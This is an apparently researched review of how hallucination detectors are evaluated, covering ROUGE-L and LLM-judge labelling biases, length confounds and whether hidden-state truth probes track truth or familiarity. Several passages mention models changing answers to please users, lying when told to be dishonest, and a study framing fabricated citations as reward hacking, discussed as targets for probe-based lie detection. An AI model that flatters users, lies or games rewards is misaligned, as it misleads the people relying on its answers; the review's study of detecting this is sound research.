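Counting the errors that a detector catches or misses requires marking every answer right or wrong. People seldom do this by hand, because comparing detectors can take tens of thousands of answers. Most researchers use a program that compares each answer with a reference answer from the dataset. The AUROC they report therefore measures how well a detector predicts the program's marks, and the program's mistakes can favour one detector over another.

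### Marking by shared words

One of the most common programs is ROUGE-L, which was designed to score summaries. It finds the longest series of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. Precision is the length of that series divided by the number of words in the answer, and recall is its length divided by the number in the reference. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two. Researchers usually count an answer as right if its F1 score reaches a threshold such as 0.3 or 0.5.

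Suppose the question is when the Forth Bridge opened and the reference answer is "1890". The answer "1890" has an F1 score of 1. "The Forth Bridge opened in 1890" has a precision of 1/6 and a recall of 1, so its F1 score is 2 × (1/6) / (1/6 + 1) = 0.29, which falls below a threshold of 0.3 and counts as wrong. Against a one-word reference, a right answer of n words scores 2/(n + 1), so every right answer of six or more words counts as wrong at this threshold.

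A long reference causes the opposite mistake. If the reference is the full sentence, the wrong answer "The Forth Bridge opened in 1790" shares five of its six words and passes with a score of 0.83. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) reports that most references in the popular question sets are only one or two words long, so the first mistake is probably more common.

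### Random errors and shared errors

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out what labelling errors do to an AUROC. In the harmless case, the errors have nothing to do with the detector's scores once we know whether an answer is really right. Their result then simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1),

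where a is the share of answers marked right that are right, and b is the share of answers marked wrong that are wrong. If both are 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.66. Every detector moves towards 0.5 in the same proportion, so the better one still wins if there are enough answers.

The ranking is no longer safe when the labelling errors and the detector's scores share a cause. Suppose that length has nothing to do with truth and half the answers are long, but the labels mark 60% of the long answers and 20% of the short ones wrong. Of 1,000 answers, the labels mark 400 wrong, 300 of them long, and 600 right, 200 of them long. A detector that reads only length gives every long answer a higher risk score than every short one. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is

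0.75 × 0.67 + ½ × (0.75 × 0.33 + 0.25 × 0.67) = 0.71,

although its true value is 0.5.

This useless detector can beat a good one. Suppose that 40% of the answers of each length are really wrong, and that the labels catch all the wrong long answers but also mark a third of the right long ones wrong and miss half of the wrong short ones. This gives the same labeled error rates of 60% for long answers and 20% for short ones, with a = 0.833 and b = 0.75. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.80, whose scores are unrelated to length, would then have a measured AUROC of 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.583 = 0.675, lower than the length counter's.

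Santilli and colleagues call this mutual bias. Length is only one possible cause. They suggest that rare words could also cause it, by both raising a model's uncertainty and reducing an answer's overlap with the reference.

### The same detectors under different labels

Santilli and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by changing only the correctness labels and keeping the answers and uncertainty estimators fixed. They compared eight estimators on four question sets, using four models of about 7 billion parameters. They labelled the answers in seven ways, some of which compared words, some compared numerical representations of meaning, and some used a language model as a judge. The ranking of the estimators changed with the labels. Answer length, used as an uncertainty score, did about as well as real estimators under the first two kinds of label but came last under the judges.

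They also had four people mark each of 450 answers, and the model judges agreed with these people best. They told the annotators to ignore their own knowledge, decide only whether the answer meant the same as the reference, and accept extra details that did not contradict the reference. An answer with the right date could therefore pass even if it also named an invented engineer, so the human marks measure agreement with a reference more directly than they measure truth.

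*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports some of the largest changes. It evaluates six detectors twice, first with ROUGE-L labels (threshold 0.3) and then with labels from GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the AUROCs for Mistral 7B on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google. EigenScore, eRank and LogDet are calculated from the model's internal representations.

| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | Judge labels |
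|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 |

The paper describes the fall in perplexity's score from 0.852 to 0.584 as 45.9%, but this divides the difference by the lower figure. Dividing by the higher figure gives 31%. Because chance is 0.5, the distance from chance is a more informative measure. It fell from 0.352 to 0.084, so perplexity lost about three quarters of its apparent advantage over guessing.

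Random errors cannot explain the differences in the table. If the judge's labels were just noisier, all six AUROCs would shrink towards 0.5 and keep the same order. Instead, semantic entropy moved from fourth place to first, and its average AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B over three question sets rose from 0.751 with ROUGE-L to 0.760 with the judge.

Length probably explains much of the fall in AUROC for EigenScore and eRank, whose scores for Mistral had correlations of 0.89 and 0.80 with length. It doesn't explain the change for perplexity well. Mistral's perplexity had a correlation of −0.42 with length, so labels that penalise long answers should have lowered its AUROC instead of raising it. Either the correlation is different on NQ-Open, or perplexity and ROUGE-L share some other bias, perhaps the one from rare words.

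A further experiment shows how easily the ROUGE-L figures change. The researchers repeated sentences in Mistral's answers, which did not affect whether the answers were true. On NQ-Open, AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four.

The case for the judge in *The Illusion of Progress* rests on 200 of Mistral's answers, each marked by three people. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

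κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In the human check, the judge's kappa was 0.72 and ROUGE-L's was 0.14. People sided with the judge more often than with ROUGE-L when the two disagreed, but the researchers had selected the answers to represent such conflicts. With only two possible marks, one labeller must be wrong in every conflict, so neither kappa applies to ordinary answers. Across all the answers, ROUGE-L did much better than 0.14 suggests. As a score without a threshold, it predicted the judge's marks with an average AUROC of 0.88 for Llama and 0.83 for Mistral.

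### Length as a rival detector

Length still matters with better labels. The next table gives AUROCs under the judge's labels, averaged over three question sets. Each prompt included five example answers before the question, so these figures are not comparable with those in the previous table.

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
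| Length-normalised entropy | 0.759 | 0.659 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| eRank | 0.678 | 0.697 |
| Length of the answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of the sampled answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Spread in length of the sampled answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |

For Mistral, the average length of the sampled answers beat every detector except semantic entropy. Judge bias may explain some of this, but wrong answers also seem to be longer on average, as they were in RAGTruth, where people supplied the labels. A detector that correlates with length may therefore be using real information, but its developer still has to show that it has incremental validity over a word count.

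This seems to conflict with Santilli and colleagues' finding that length ranked last under judge labels. The difference may be because they asked for a single brief sentence, which leaves length less room to vary. In *The Illusion of Progress*, the models often did not follow the instruction to be concise.

Researchers can also make a method look better than it is, even by accident, through their choice of labels. Ielanskyi and colleagues first ranked 14 scores using the average result from several judges, then looked for the labelling rule that suited each score best. Perplexity finished in the top three 12.5% of the time with the judges and 44% of the time with its most favourable rule. For answer length, the figures were 31% and 56%. A developer who tries several thresholds and reports the best result may show a similar gain without having improved the detector.

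### What the judge is asked to mark

A judge can also apply the wrong criterion. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, collected 900 answers from three small models to 300 general questions, and a person marked each answer for factual correctness. They then gave seven LLM judges different prompts. One counted anything the reference did not support as a hallucination, while another counted only contradictions of the reference and false specific claims.

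If the reference is "1890", the answer "It opened in 1890 and crosses the Firth of Forth" fails under the first prompt and passes under the second. GPT-5.4 marked 144 of Mistral's 147 correct answers as wrong under the first prompt and 40 under the second, and its kappa with the human marks rose from 0.02 to 0.62. Claude Opus 4.7's kappa on the same answers rose only from 0.69 to 0.71, so it had apparently applied the first prompt more leniently.

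The second prompt was also more structured, which might have helped by itself. Valjakka and colleagues tested this with GPT-5-mini by writing a structured version of the first prompt and a terse version of the second. Adding structure did not detectably improve the first prompt, and removing it did not harm the second, so the difference between the original prompts came from the criterion.

These results qualify the advice to use a judge to reduce length bias. Additional details make an answer longer, so a judge that penalises them reintroduces that bias. When Valjakka and colleagues removed the additional details from a set of answers, the share of correct answers that the judge marked wrong under the first prompt fell from 53% to 23%.

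With the factual prompt, the four commercial judges had kappas between 0.60 and 0.78, depending on the judge and the model that wrote the answers. ROUGE-L had kappas of only 0.35 to 0.47, even though the researchers had tuned its threshold on other answers from the same model. The tuned thresholds were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the usual 0.3 or 0.5. Two people who independently marked 300 of the answers had a kappa of 0.81.

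### Whether the verdict moves when it should

A high kappa shows that a judge is usually right about a particular sample of answers, but not what the judge responds to. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for a valid judge in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. The judge's verdict should stay the same after an edit that preserves the construct, and it should change after a small edit that changes the construct. Invariance is the share of edits of the first kind that leave the verdict unchanged, and sensitivity is the share of edits of the second kind that change it. Both are necessary, because a judge that gives every text the same mark has perfect invariance and no sensitivity.

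They tested whether judges could tell when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Suppose a study supports the sentence "The drug may reduce swelling in mice". Replacing "mice" with "mammals" widens the claim, and deleting "may" strengthens it. Either edit should change the verdict, but reordering the clauses should not. Three people, rather than a model, independently labelled which edits mattered. This left 246 meaningful edits and 96 harmless ones.

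Each judge graded the claims on a scale, and the researchers chose the cut-off that turned grades into verdicts. They compared the judges at cut-offs where invariance, the share of harmless edits that left the verdict unchanged, was at least 0.90. Invariance averaged 0.945 across seven judges. Sensitivity, the share of meaningful edits that changed the verdict, averaged 0.319 and ranged from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Verdicts changed after 45% of the edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as "some" to "all", but after only 21% of those that removed a hedge.

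The figure of 0.319 does not estimate how many factual errors a judge detects, because overclaiming is subtler than a wrong date and most of the seven judges are small models. All seven judges in the study by Valjakka and colleagues passed a test on simple cases of right and wrong answers. The 0.319 result matters more for detectors applied to long reports or medical summaries, where the error may be that "may cause" has become "causes".

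The invariance figure of 0.945 does not measure whether the judges ignore length. Chen and colleagues had planned two further harmless edits, padding a sentence and elaborating on it, but dropped both because the annotators disagreed too often about whether the edits changed the claim.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested length bias directly, using about 541,000 verdicts by 21 judges. On MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with human votes, the correlation between the difference in length between the two answers and the judge's choice was below 0.011 for every judge. This supports the view that judges are less biased by length than ROUGE-L is, but choosing the better of two answers is a different task from marking one answer right or wrong.

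The same study shows why a judge's consistency is poor evidence of its validity. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly the same verdicts when they saw the same pairs again, with a reliability above 0.95, but both were biased by the order of the answers. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the first answer half the time. Qwen's rate differed from half by 19 percentage points, and Gemini's by 12.5.

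### What agreement with people is worth

A developer who wants to validate a judge will often compare it with a public set of human labels or preferences. Chen and colleagues examined five such sets by training simple predictors that see only surface features, such as length, punctuation and formatting. Four of the sets consist of pairs of answers, and there the predictors picked the preferred answer 55% to 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. (The fifth set has ratings of single answers, so it has no comparable figure.)

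The highest figure, 67%, was for the human votes in MT-Bench. The 21 judges in the study by Norman and colleagues agreed with 79% to 85% of the votes that were not ties. They therefore beat surface features alone by only 12 to 18 points, much less than their lead over guessing. The predictive power of surface features also makes the near-zero correlations with length surprising. If people's votes partly follow length and judges mostly agree with people, the judges' verdicts should follow length too. Perhaps the simple predictors relied more on formatting.

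Trying to remove such a bias can reverse it. According to Chen and colleagues, RewardBench, another of the sets, was designed to prevent longer answers from winning by making the preferred answer no longer than its rival. In the released data, a rule that always picks the shorter answer is right for 59.7% of the pairs, so length still helps predict the preferred answer, but in the opposite direction.

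Raw percentages also make agreement look better than it is. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that every judge's percentage agreement exceeded its kappa by 34 to 41 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.51. Chance agreement explains only part of this gap, because correcting 85% for chance gives 0.70 when two outcomes are equally common. The rest probably arises because the percentage leaves out ties and kappa includes them.

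### Different models, different scores

If LLM judges measure the property named in the prompt, the choice of judge should matter little. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) tested this outside hallucination research. Seven inexpensive models from different developers scored the same transcripts of 1,946 earnings calls, in which executives answer analysts' questions. Each model scored 13 properties, including sentiment, uncertainty and political risk, using identical definitions and scales.

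The rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.52. It was 0.85 for sentiment and 0.32 for integrity. About 34% of the variation in scores came from differences between transcripts that showed up across models. Another 33% came from some models scoring consistently higher than others, and the rest from differences between models that varied by transcript. When executives of the retailer Best Buy discussed import tariffs on one call, OpenAI's model cited the tariffs and gave the call 0.75 for political risk. Alibaba's Qwen also mentioned the tariffs but gave it 0.

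More precise instructions did not solve the problem. When the researchers asked the models to count specific details such as names and dates and divide by the number of words, the average correlation was 0.23, the lowest of all. The models had mostly invented the word counts, and using the true counts raised the correlation to 0.47. Asking the models how confident they were did not identify the unreliable scores either. When both models in a pair reported relatively high confidence, their average correlation was slightly lower, at 0.48.

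Averaging several judges reduces some of these problems. In the evaluation by Ielanskyi and colleagues, the standard deviation of an estimated AUROC could reach 0.04 with a single judge, giving a 95% interval of about ±0.08. Using four judges with different prompts roughly halved that standard deviation. But right-or-wrong marks depend on how strict each judge is, and averaging corrects this less well. For the earnings calls, the seven models' average score had a reliability of 0.84 for ranking the transcripts but only 0.72 for the level of the scores.

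Averaging also does not remove bias that the judges share. The seven models agreed closely on sentiment, but their average score correlated at only 0.29 with an established measure that counts positive and negative words. The models may well be the better measure, since word counts are crude, but their agreement with one another cannot establish this, because Campbell and Fiske's argument about similar methods applies to them too.

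*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting for a judge's known error rates can also backfire when comparing models. Suppose model A is wrong 20% of the time and model B 25%. The judge catches 90% of the wrong answers from both, but it wrongly rejects 20% of A's right answers, because A adds details, and only 5% of B's. It therefore marks 34% of A's answers and 26% of B's as wrong. If a researcher measures the judge's error rates on B and uses them to correct both figures, B's estimated error rate is 25%, but A's is (0.34 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 34%, so A appears clearly worse than B even though it is wrong less often.

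### When a judge is the best available label

Researchers can grade some tasks without a judge. Unit tests can check whether a program works, and a script can check whether a text follows a rule about its wording. On a set of writing tasks with such rules, Ielanskyi and colleagues found that most judges' labels led to a quite different ranking of uncertainty estimators than the exact check did. Only the largest judges, with a prompt adapted to the task, came closer to the exact check's ranking.

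No such check exists for most factual questions with free-text answers. For these, a strong judge with a prompt that allows true additions usually gives the best practical label, because labels based on shared words are much worse. Researchers still need to test the judge against people who apply the same criterion to the same kind of answer. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) did this for a benchmark of code hallucinations with 138 responses. The judge agreed with the human labels on the outcome 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.91. When the judge and the human labellers both called a response a hallucination, they agreed on the type of behaviour only 67% of the time, so a judge that is good enough for one label may not be for another. The 94% is probably a little high, because the researchers reconsidered their own labels wherever the judge disagreed.

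The human labels contain errors too. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) compared two language models' judgments with the human labels in two sets of summaries, one of them SummEval. On about 9% of the examples, the models agreed with each other and contradicted the label. People re-examined these conflicts and decided that 73% of the disputed SummEval summaries did contain a hallucination. The models' accuracy rose under the revised labels, partly because nobody re-examined the examples where the models agreed with the original label, even though both might have been wrong.

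A judge can also agree with people on most answers but make errors mostly in one direction. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a judge agreed with human labels on 95.3% of 1,853 answers. It marked only 4 of the 873 wrong answers as right, but it marked 83 of the 980 right answers as wrong, typically because they were hedged or incomplete. If a detector gave those 83 answers the highest risk scores and ranked the others at random, its AUROC would be 0.54 with the judge's labels and 0.46 with the human labels.

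That difference of 0.09 is larger than many of the gaps between detectors that researchers report as progress. It is most likely to matter for detectors that respond to hedging, such as a model's stated confidence. Using the same model as both detector and judge creates a similar risk, as Santilli and colleagues warn. A model that has wrongly learned that the Forth Bridge opened in 1889 may express confidence in that answer and then, as the judge, mark it correct.

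## What detectors that read internal states pick up

For every token it processes, a language model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, at each of its layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, that is 4,096 numbers at each of 32 layers. Some detectors use these numbers instead of the answer's text, which could work if a model represents a statement as false even while writing it. Many are trained on correctness labels, so if the labels penalise long answers, the detectors can learn to do the same.

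### Probes and geometric statistics

The most common detector of this kind is a probe, a small classifier that sees only the hidden states. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, describe how to train one. Researchers feed the model statements labelled true or false, record the hidden state at the last word from one layer, and adjust the probe until its output is close to 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones. The simplest probe computes

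p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h)),

where h is the hidden state and w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. Researchers often call w a "truth direction". But with thousands of weights to adjust, a probe can exploit anything that differs between the two groups of statements. *Not One Belief* (2026) warns that a probe may simply learn the labelled task, in which case its accuracy reveals little about what the model represents.

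Geometric statistics need no labels. If the rows of a matrix H are the hidden states of a response's m tokens, the eigenvalues λ of HHᵀ describe how widely those states spread in different directions. The hidden score is the log-determinant of HHᵀ divided by m, or (1/m) Σ ln λ. Matrix entropy is −Σ q ln q, where q is each eigenvalue's share of the total. The exponential of such an entropy is an effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which the states spread.

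The hidden score and matrix entropy are both supposed to show how diffuse the states are, but they can disagree. For two tokens, eigenvalues of 4 and 4 give the same hidden score as eigenvalues of 16 and 1, which is 1.39. The first pair has a matrix entropy of 0.69 and an effective rank of 2, while the second has a matrix entropy of 0.22 and an effective rank of 1.25.

### Near-perfect scores on one dataset

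*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of at least 0.997 for probes on HaluEval's questions, which is typical of the encouraging results. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, show why such a figure is hard to interpret. They got 0.98 on HaluEval by comparing the words of the answers, without using hidden states. In their set-up, the prompt contained both the right answer and the fabricated one, so the hidden states could reflect the same differences in wording.

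The DRIFT probe scored 0.96 on HaluEval when the answers were prewritten, with the false ones fabricated by ChatGPT, but only 0.62 when the model had to write its own. Some of that drop may be because a model's natural errors are harder to detect than ChatGPT's fabrications. Even so, the 0.96 is weak evidence of how DRIFT would perform in use.

### Changing one property at a time

Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, tested three statistics with a method that could be used for almost any metric. They started with 550 correct answers to questions about multiplication, the dates of historical events and the number of times a word appears in a list. A typical response was "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438". They then changed one property of the response at a time and checked whether each statistic rose. If a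 statistic measures only factual correctness, its AUROC should be high for changes that make the answer wrong and about 0.5 for changes that leave it true.

The table shows results for the most severe version of each change, pooled across the three subjects. The attention score is the average logarithm of each token's attention to itself.

| Change to the response | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
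|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Less confidence | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Irrelevant to the question | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Incoherent | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Incomplete | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

All three statistics responded much more to irrelevance than to error. The irrelevant responses were true statements that answered a different question, so the scores clearly lack discriminant validity as measures of truth. The figures for wrong numbers may slightly overstate detection, since each is the best result from 32 layers.

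The experiment also shows how hard it is to change only one property of a response. The researchers made responses incoherent by repeating them with conflicting answers, which made them several times longer, and made them incomplete by cutting off the last 30%. Matrix entropy cannot exceed ln m, so it tends to rise with the number of tokens, while the attention score tends to fall because each token divides its attention among more tokens. Repetition also adds near-copies of the same hidden states, which lowers the hidden score. Each statistic rose in one of the last two rows and fell in the other, as it would if it were responding to length.

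The confidence row has a different problem. The milder versions added "probably" or "maybe", but the most severe one added "not", which made the statement false rather than hesitant ("The answer is not 2438"). A stricter design would include a longer response that is still coherent and keep negation separate from confidence.

### How the subject moves the scores

When used to detect wrong numbers, the hidden score had an AUROC of 0.92 on multiplication, 0.69 on history and 0.53 on counting, but 0.57 when Yeats and colleagues pooled the subjects. Pooling lowers the AUROC because a statistic's typical value differs between subjects. If right answers score 1 and wrong answers 2 in mathematics, and right answers score 5 and wrong answers 6 in history, the AUROC is 1 within each subject but 0.75 overall, because a wrong answer in mathematics scores lower than a right one in history.

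To remove this effect, the researchers made six copies of each response, each with the answer changed by a different amount (−5, −2, −1, 1, 2 or 5). They subtracted the copies' average score from the response's score and divided the difference by the copies' standard deviation. For the smallest errors, this raised the attention score's pooled AUROC by 34 points, to 0.89. The other two statistics gained about 40 points and reached 0.96.

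This is the study's best evidence that the statistics contain information about correctness, because the copies share the original's subject, question and wording. However, normalising changes the score into a measure of how much an answer stands out from its neighbours. When an answer is wrong by 1, one of those neighbours is the right answer. It is also less obvious how to write the copies when the answer is a person or a cause. The results come from one model and one sentence template, and the model read the responses rather than writing them.

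### Recognising the task instead of the error

Differences between the tasks in a dataset can also make a detector look better than it is. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found this on RAGTruth, which combines answering questions, summarising news and describing a business from JSON data. In the test set for Llama 2 7B, about 82% of the business descriptions contained a hallucination, compared with 35% of the answers and 34% of the summaries.

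The researchers therefore tried a rule that flags every JSON response and nothing else. It catches 54% of the hallucinated responses and wrongly flags 12% of the others, which gives an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.54 − 0.12)/2 = 0.71. ReDeEP, the leading detector at the time, scored 0.73 or 0.75 depending on the version, and SAPLMA, an earlier probe, scored 0.70. A probe trained on the hidden states also detected whether the task used JSON, with an AUROC of 1.0.

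Within each task, ReDeEP scored well below its overall score, at 0.64 for answers, 0.58 for summaries and 0.40 for JSON responses. These results are stronger evidence that it detects the task than similar AUROCs, which aren't enough to show this alone. Simple linear probes did better within tasks, at 0.64 to 0.69, so the hidden states do seem to contain some information about errors.

That information did not carry over to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The five detectors moved from RAGTruth to SQuAD had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.55. This test may somewhat understate how well detectors can transfer, because the researchers used the layers and settings that worked best on all of RAGTruth, where recognising JSON improves the score. Another layer might have transferred better. Also, people labelled the RAGTruth answers, while an LLM judge labelled the SQuAD ones.

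Hussain and Kantarcioglu found a similar pattern with newer models. DRIFT had an AUROC of 0.80 when they trained and tested it on HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields, but between 0.48 and 0.60 when they tested the same probe on five other datasets. A version trained on medical questions scored 0.33 on HaluBench, so it tended to rank right answers as riskier than wrong ones. They conclude that probes transfer only between datasets built in the same way, but their best transfer, 0.73, was from HaluEval to HaluBench, which they put in different groups.

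### Negation and wording

The best-known test of a truth probe is to negate the statements. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the SAPLMA probes for the 2023 model LLaMA 30B and trained them on statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects. The probes correctly classified 81% to 83% of statements about scientific facts, a subject left out of the training. They got only 37% to 41% right on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", compared with about 50% for guessing.

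Accuracy below chance means that the probes often classified a negated statement the same way as the original. They may have detected whether the words usually appear together, which adding "not" barely changes. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on negated facts to only 53–60%. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that labels cannot separate truth from a feature that accompanies it in the training data. More examples rule out some of these features, but others may remain.

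Later results are more favourable. For *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". The probes in layers 4 to 10 had AUROCs near 0 on negated sentences, which means they reversed true and false almost perfectly. Probes from the middle layers onwards transferred well. The choice of layer cannot fully explain the earlier failure, though, because Levinstein and Herrmann used layers 52 to 60 of a 60-layer model.

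Unusual wording also makes probes less accurate. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos to true and false statements, translated them, or rearranged them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. Accuracy fell as the wording became less familiar to the model, even though the researchers retrained the probes on the altered statements. The drop therefore can't be explained entirely by probes failing to transfer from the original wording to the new wording. The hidden states seem to separate true from false less clearly when the wording is strange, although typos and machine translation may also have obscured the meaning of some statements.

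### Truth or familiarity?

A model is usually right about things that appear often in its training data, so a probe could do well by detecting familiarity rather than correctness. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, separated the two by dividing errors into two kinds. A model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is probably using a real association between the two names, whereas one that invents a birthplace for someone obscure has no such association.

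To classify the errors, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. An error counted as "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. They then trained separate detectors to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3 8B.

| Detector | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
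|---|---|---|
| Probe of the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe of the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe of attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views detected unassociated errors almost as well as the probes did, even though they don't measure whether a particular answer is true. The probes lost most of their advantage over guessing when the errors involved real associations. This fits the experiments with invented surnames, in which a misleading pattern also made errors look like knowledge.

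Some of the difficulty comes from the definition, because the researchers selected associated errors for their internal resemblance to correct answers. But the probes could learn any remaining difference from 1,000 examples of each, and the best still reached only 0.69. That is above chance, so hidden states may contain some information about truth beyond familiarity.

Associated errors made up only 16% of all errors, but about 29% among the most popular subjects. Because they are a small share overall, a detector can miss them and still have a high overall AUROC. A detector that works well on a test set full of obscure people may therefore do worse for users who mostly ask about famous ones.

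### Or difficulty?

Question difficulty is another possible shortcut, and the evidence on it is mixed. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) compares a probe for fabricated citations with one trained to predict question difficulty, a comparison the researchers had committed to in advance. On hard questions, the fabrication probe had an AUROC of 0.895 and the difficulty probe 0.530. This is good evidence against difficulty as an explanation, provided that the measure of difficulty was sound, since a probe trained on a poor measure would be easy to beat.

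Correctness seems harder to separate from difficulty. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved the accuracy of predictions by only 2.4 percentage points over features of the prompt and the question's broad category. Among obscure questions alone, they lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reported nearly equal AUROCs for hidden states (0.683) and for question features combined with token probabilities (0.681).

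The study of looped models also compared right and wrong answers to the same question, which holds difficulty constant. Its probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs. This is not strong evidence for a correctness signal, because in a second set of pairs the right answer usually came later in the text than the wrong one, and the probe's signal followed this timing. Length can be an even simpler explanation for a probe's results. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), two probes of models' step-by-step reasoning did worse than a rule based on length in all 20 runs.

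### The case for probes

Many developers need a detector for only one kind of question, and a probe may be their best choice. Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, tested four small models on TriviaQA. Their probe had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90, compared with 0.79 to 0.84 for semantic entropy. A probe that relies on familiarity can still predict errors well if familiarity correlates with accuracy on the questions users ask, although that would not make it a measure of truth.

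Some probes transfer in ways that are hard to attribute to a shortcut. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" and used it to separate true from false statements about cities, with an average AUROC of 0.96. Sums and statements about cities share little wording. The average rose to 1.0 when the prompt asked whether the statement was correct. With that prompt, however, the probe may have read the yes or no that the model was about to give, so it might add nothing to asking the model.

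A probe trained to check how many of two cities were in a given country transferred poorly to lists of five cities, with an AUROC of only 0.57. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) makes the most developed case for a general truth signal. The researchers trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fiction and ethical claims. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others, but they did little better than chance, at about 0.55, when the model changed its answer to please a user or when the prompt told it to be dishonest. A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. The researchers conclude that a general truth direction exists and that narrow training data fail to reveal it.

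The failures are weaker evidence against a truth probe than they appear. When the prompt asked for dishonesty, true statements were labeled as lies because the user expected false ones, so a probe that tracks truth should disagree with those labels. Honesty and truth are different constructs, and treating them as one because both are measured with a "lie detector" would be the jingle fallacy.

The success of joint training is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the probe was trained on examples from every dataset it was tested on and could have combined several narrow signals. This is less likely because the researchers found several unrelated directions that each worked across all the datasets. But pushing the model's hidden states along the most general directions made its answers slightly worse, while pushing along narrower ones made it more confident in correct answers. The model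 may therefore encode a general truth signal without using it to choose its answers.

More varied training data seem to help. Poulis and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues in which probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred better than those trained on one. It remains to be shown that such a probe works on a kind of error absent from all its training datasets.

### What a truth probe would have to get right

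The most informative test would compare false statements about familiar subjects with true statements about obscure ones. A truth probe should rate "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" as riskier than a correct birthplace for someone almost unknown, while a familiarity probe should rate the correct statement as riskier. Researchers would need many such pairs, with similar wording and length. They would also have to check that the model knows the obscure facts, since a truth probe could otherwise fail because the model lacks the information.

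*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) argues that a probe that assigns incoherent truth values has not revealed the model's judgement. For example, a probe that gives a statement a 90% chance of being true should give its negation about 10%.

Researchers should then fix the weights, layer and threshold before trying the probe on a new subject and a new kind of error. The probe should beat simple rules based on length, popularity and task, both within each task and overall. Researchers should also test it again if the model is trained further. In the study by Ying and colleagues, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements detected answers changed to please a user with an AUROC of 0.74 in the original Llama 70B, but only 0.62 in the version trained for chat.

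## Separating reliability from general capability

Probes and uncertainty estimators score single answers. Researchers and buyers compare whole models using benchmarks of truthfulness, calibration or honesty. General capability confounds these comparisons because a model that knows more gets more answers right on almost any test. A benchmark named "truthfulness" may therefore mostly measure general capability. If so, treating it as a measure of something other than accuracy would be the jangle fallacy.

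### Truthfulness and calibration

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether reliability metrics measure something separate from general capability. It used the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Each model's capability score was its value on the first principal component, the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varied most between models. This component accounted for about 71% of the variation across the benchmarks.

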